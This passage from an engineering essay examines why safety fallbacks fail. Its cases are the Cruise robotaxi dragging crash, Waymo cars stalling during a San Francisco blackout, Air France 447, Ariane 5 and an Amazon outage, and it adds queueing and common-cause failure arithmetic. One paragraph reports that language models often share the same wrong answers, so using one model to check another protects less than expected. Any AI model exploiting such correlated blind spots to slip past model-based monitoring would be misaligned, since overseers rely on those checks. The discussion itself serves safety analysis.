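| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
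| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, by Exponent's own figures, the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent also says that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on, as the car did, without finding out what had happened.

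The car was in a safe state for a twentieth of a second, but left it because its software had wrongly inferred where the pedestrian was. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It classed the crash as a side impact, which required a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a place to stop further on. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the sensor reading or the map had been right.

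The software had also stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person shortly before the impact, but this made no difference because after a crash it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, so a monitor looking for broken parts would have detected nothing when the car moved off. Like Simplex, Cruise's fallback had no protection against wrong measurements, and it relied on the same view of the scene that had just proved wrong.

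A much cruder check ended the dragging. With the pedestrian's body holding back the car, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check used wheel sensors instead of the cameras and lidar, so it didn't need to identify a pedestrian. But it took four seconds to trigger, and the car took another three to stop.

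Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. People could therefore understand camera images the software had misread, and a short wait would probably have been enough. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists two precautions that could have prevented the dragging: waiting for remote confirmation before moving, and keeping a safety driver in the car. Koopman suggests Cruise's designers may have wanted cars out of the way quickly because the company had faced heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

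Koopman argues that pulling over, which is meant to bring a car to a minimal risk condition, minimizes risk only relative to the alternatives the designers considered. Staying still was right when a person was under the car but would be wrong on a railway crossing. He proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath it.

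Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in the just over five million miles the fleet had driven was between 5% and 39%. Cruise estimated the rate only after the crash, in a three-week review of driving records and simulations. It then changed the collision software so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances. This change corrects only one wrong conclusion. Koopman's rule would also cover others that nobody has yet discovered.

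### When a whole fleet asks for help

Waiting for advice is safe only if the advice arrives. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to cross.

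According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) says in a later filing with the state's utilities regulator that some signals were out from about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots.

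The filing reports 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that not all of the stops were at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other 60 or so someone had to fetch it.

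The stops still had serious effects. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was supposed to help people clear stopped cars, but the surge had overloaded it too. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each one separately.

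Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. In early 2026 it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One helper for about every 43 cars can be plenty when cars run into difficulty at different times, but is far too few when one event causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

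A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the helpers of a large fleet can clear 40 requests a minute. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ per minute, and handling times follow the usual exponential model, the average wait for a free helper is at most

1/(40 − λ) minutes.

That is 3 seconds at 20 requests a minute and still only 30 seconds at 38. Above 40 the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. At 100 requests a minute it grows by 60 a minute, so after half an hour

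60 × 30 = 1,800 requests

are waiting, and a new one will take 1,800/40 = 45 minutes to reach a helper. Even if demand then falls back to 20 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour and a half. An operator watching only the average wait would see little sign of trouble until the rate was close to 40.

Hiring enough helpers for the surge would mean having two and a half times as many, most of them idle on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If software changes cut them from 100 a minute to 30, no queue builds up. Waymo has taken this approach and can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals as expected and request help less often. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. In the example, withdrawing the cars after ten minutes would leave 600 requests waiting instead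 of 1,800.

These changes are sensible, but they respond to the previous emergency, and marking a blackout will not help if an earthquake blocks roads and damages the mobile network that connects cars to their helpers. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that after such a poor response to a power cut, regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup for remote operations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

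If no reply comes within, say, a minute, letting the car act alone is probably right at a traffic light that is out, because the law already tells drivers what to do there. After a collision, it would be reckless. A developer can set a separate default for each kind of request, but there is no such rule for an event nobody has foreseen.

Waiting also uses energy. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, a number of Waymo's electric cars stopped in San Francisco's holiday traffic, and the fire department and company staff needed several hours to clear them. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that the cars had apparently run out of charge. If so, they could use standing still as a fallback only until their batteries ran out. Suppose a car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw a total of 3 kilowatts. With 9 kilowatt-hours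 left in its battery, the car can wait three hours before it can no longer move aside or respond to a helper. A planner therefore has to reserve enough charge to reach a parking place, just as an aircraft carries enough fuel to reach another airport.

### Handing over to people

Many fallbacks end with a person taking control. The theorems on asking for help assume a competent mentor who can answer in time, but automation makes such a mentor harder to find. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that couldn't be automated. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, but experiments show that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

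Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge notes that an operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. The operator must also know what the process has been doing. In plants run by hand, she says, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators don't have that time when an automated system fails without warning. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

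The standard example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. Keeping the aircraft level at its existing power would have been enough, and other crews had come through the same fault safely.

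Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data it depended on. When the co-pilot correctly, but briefly, lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

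The fallback was adequate in principle, since trained pilots can fly an A330 by hand. It failed because two people had to understand the situation within seconds, at night, while flying by hand at an altitude where they had hardly ever practised it. A driver who has been reading for an hour faces a similar demand when the car returns control.

Remote helpers for driverless cars have an easier task. They advise a car that is usually standing still, and they answer many requests a day, so their skills stay fresh. Most of them can't drive the car. At Waymo, only the US-based event response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But remote helpers have limited capacity, so requests may have to wait. Putting a safety driver in each car avoids that wait, but the driver may stop paying attention.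 In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone, according to US accident investigators.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either with the real controls or in a simulator. But she added that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and that engineers may not know how a system will behave under faults they can predict but have never experienced. Training therefore has the same limits as simulating rare events for software.

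### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often reply that no single fallback has to be perfect, because a second one can cover for it. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that some event disables both of them 0.5% of the time. Whatever else happens, they fail together at least once in 200, which is 50 times as often. Adding a third safeguard brings the independent figure down to one in a million, but if the same event disables all three, the real figure stays at about one in 200.

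Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing each safeguard separately will not reveal it, because each one still fails 1% of the time. There are usually too few recorded joint failures to estimate their rate. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure to support the figure of one in 10,000, and the trials must include the conditions that might disable both safeguards.

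A rare event that creates the need for a fallback may also disable it. A fallback should therefore be judged by how often it fails when the main system is already in trouble, and its record on ordinary days may be a poor guide to that. The fire at the San Francisco substation turned off the traffic lights, slowed traffic, caused a surge of requests to the helpers and tied up the emergency hotline. It also cut power to some of Waymo's own facilities, which led the company to begin returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm. On the Air France flight, ice affected several airspeed sensors that were meant to back each other up.

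A backup that runs the same software as the main system is a particularly poor safeguard. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation units. Both shut down because the same calculation produced a number too large for its storage space. The backup failed a fraction of a second before the active unit, so it could not take over, and the rocket broke up soon afterwards.

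An obvious remedy is for separate teams to write the two programs. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs.

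The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same logical mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Using separate teams does not remove this problem if some cases are harder to get right, and rare events are likely to be among them.

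Critics objected that students working on one small problem don't represent professional teams, and that Knight and Leveson had not followed the recommended procedures for keeping versions different. The exact numbers may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the experiment showed that independence can't be assumed. Separate versions still helped. In a follow-up analysis, Knight and Leveson combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average group failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

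Language models may share mistakes in a similar way, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one public set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A developer who uses one model to check another should expect less protection than the two models' error rates suggest.

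Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they use different information and work on different principles. Cruise's wheel-speed check, for example, would have worked equally well in fog or with a broken lidar. A speed governor or a mechanical brake has even less in common with a neural network. Engineers can also check each pair of safeguards for a single event that would disable both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, map, phone network or group of helpers, though they can remove only the shared causes they think of.

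### Fallbacks that nobody uses

Software engineers have a more basic objection, that fallback code often doesn't work because it hardly ever runs. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson describes a failure at the company in about 2001. Its web servers kept local copies of delivery times to avoid looking them up in a central database each time. If its copy was unavailable, a server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then the local copies failed on all the servers at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the load locked it up. The website and the warehouses around the world that used the same database went down.

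Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times. Gabrielson concludes that fallbacks are hard to test, can themselves fail and often make an outage worse. He prefers to make the normal path more reliable. The failure closely resembles what happened to Waymo during the power cut, when each car's request was also reasonable by itself.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 real failures in five widely used data systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the cause was that the software mishandled a manageable error it had already detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have found the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

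The usual reply is to run the fallback so often that its faults show up on an ordinary day. Suppose that updates to a system break its fallback at random, once a year on average, and that a test always reveals the fault and engineers repair it at once. If λ is the rate of such faults and T the time between tests, the fallback is out of order for a fraction

1 − (1 − exp(−λT))/(λT)

of the time, which is roughly λT/2 when tests are frequent.

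| Time between tests | Share of the time the fallback is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 37% |
| One month | 4% |
| One day | 0.14% |

Gabrielson accepts that a fallback can be worthwhile if it runs in production all the time, for example when a service regularly divides its work between two sources. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of its servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A car company could test its fallbacks in a similar way by having its cars pull over at quiet times, or by switching a few of them to the backup computer each day.

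The procedures people follow need the same practice. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it after the October crash because it took too much manual work. The company's contractors at the scene and in Arizona knew that the pedestrian had suffered serious injuries, yet Cruise first classified the crash internally as a minor collision. Most of the company did not learn that the car had dragged her until a message went out at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman recommends regular crisis exercises and notes that the investigation contains no mention of them.

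Routine exercises mainly find faults that appear under routine conditions. Testing every day that a car pulls over correctly on a clear street does not establish what it will do with a person underneath it. Shutting down one server at a time would not have revealed what happened at Amazon when all the local copies failed together. Operators can also rehearse larger failures, for instance by sending a thousand simulated requests to the helpers within a few minutes, or by cutting a test fleet off from its helpers and map at the same time.
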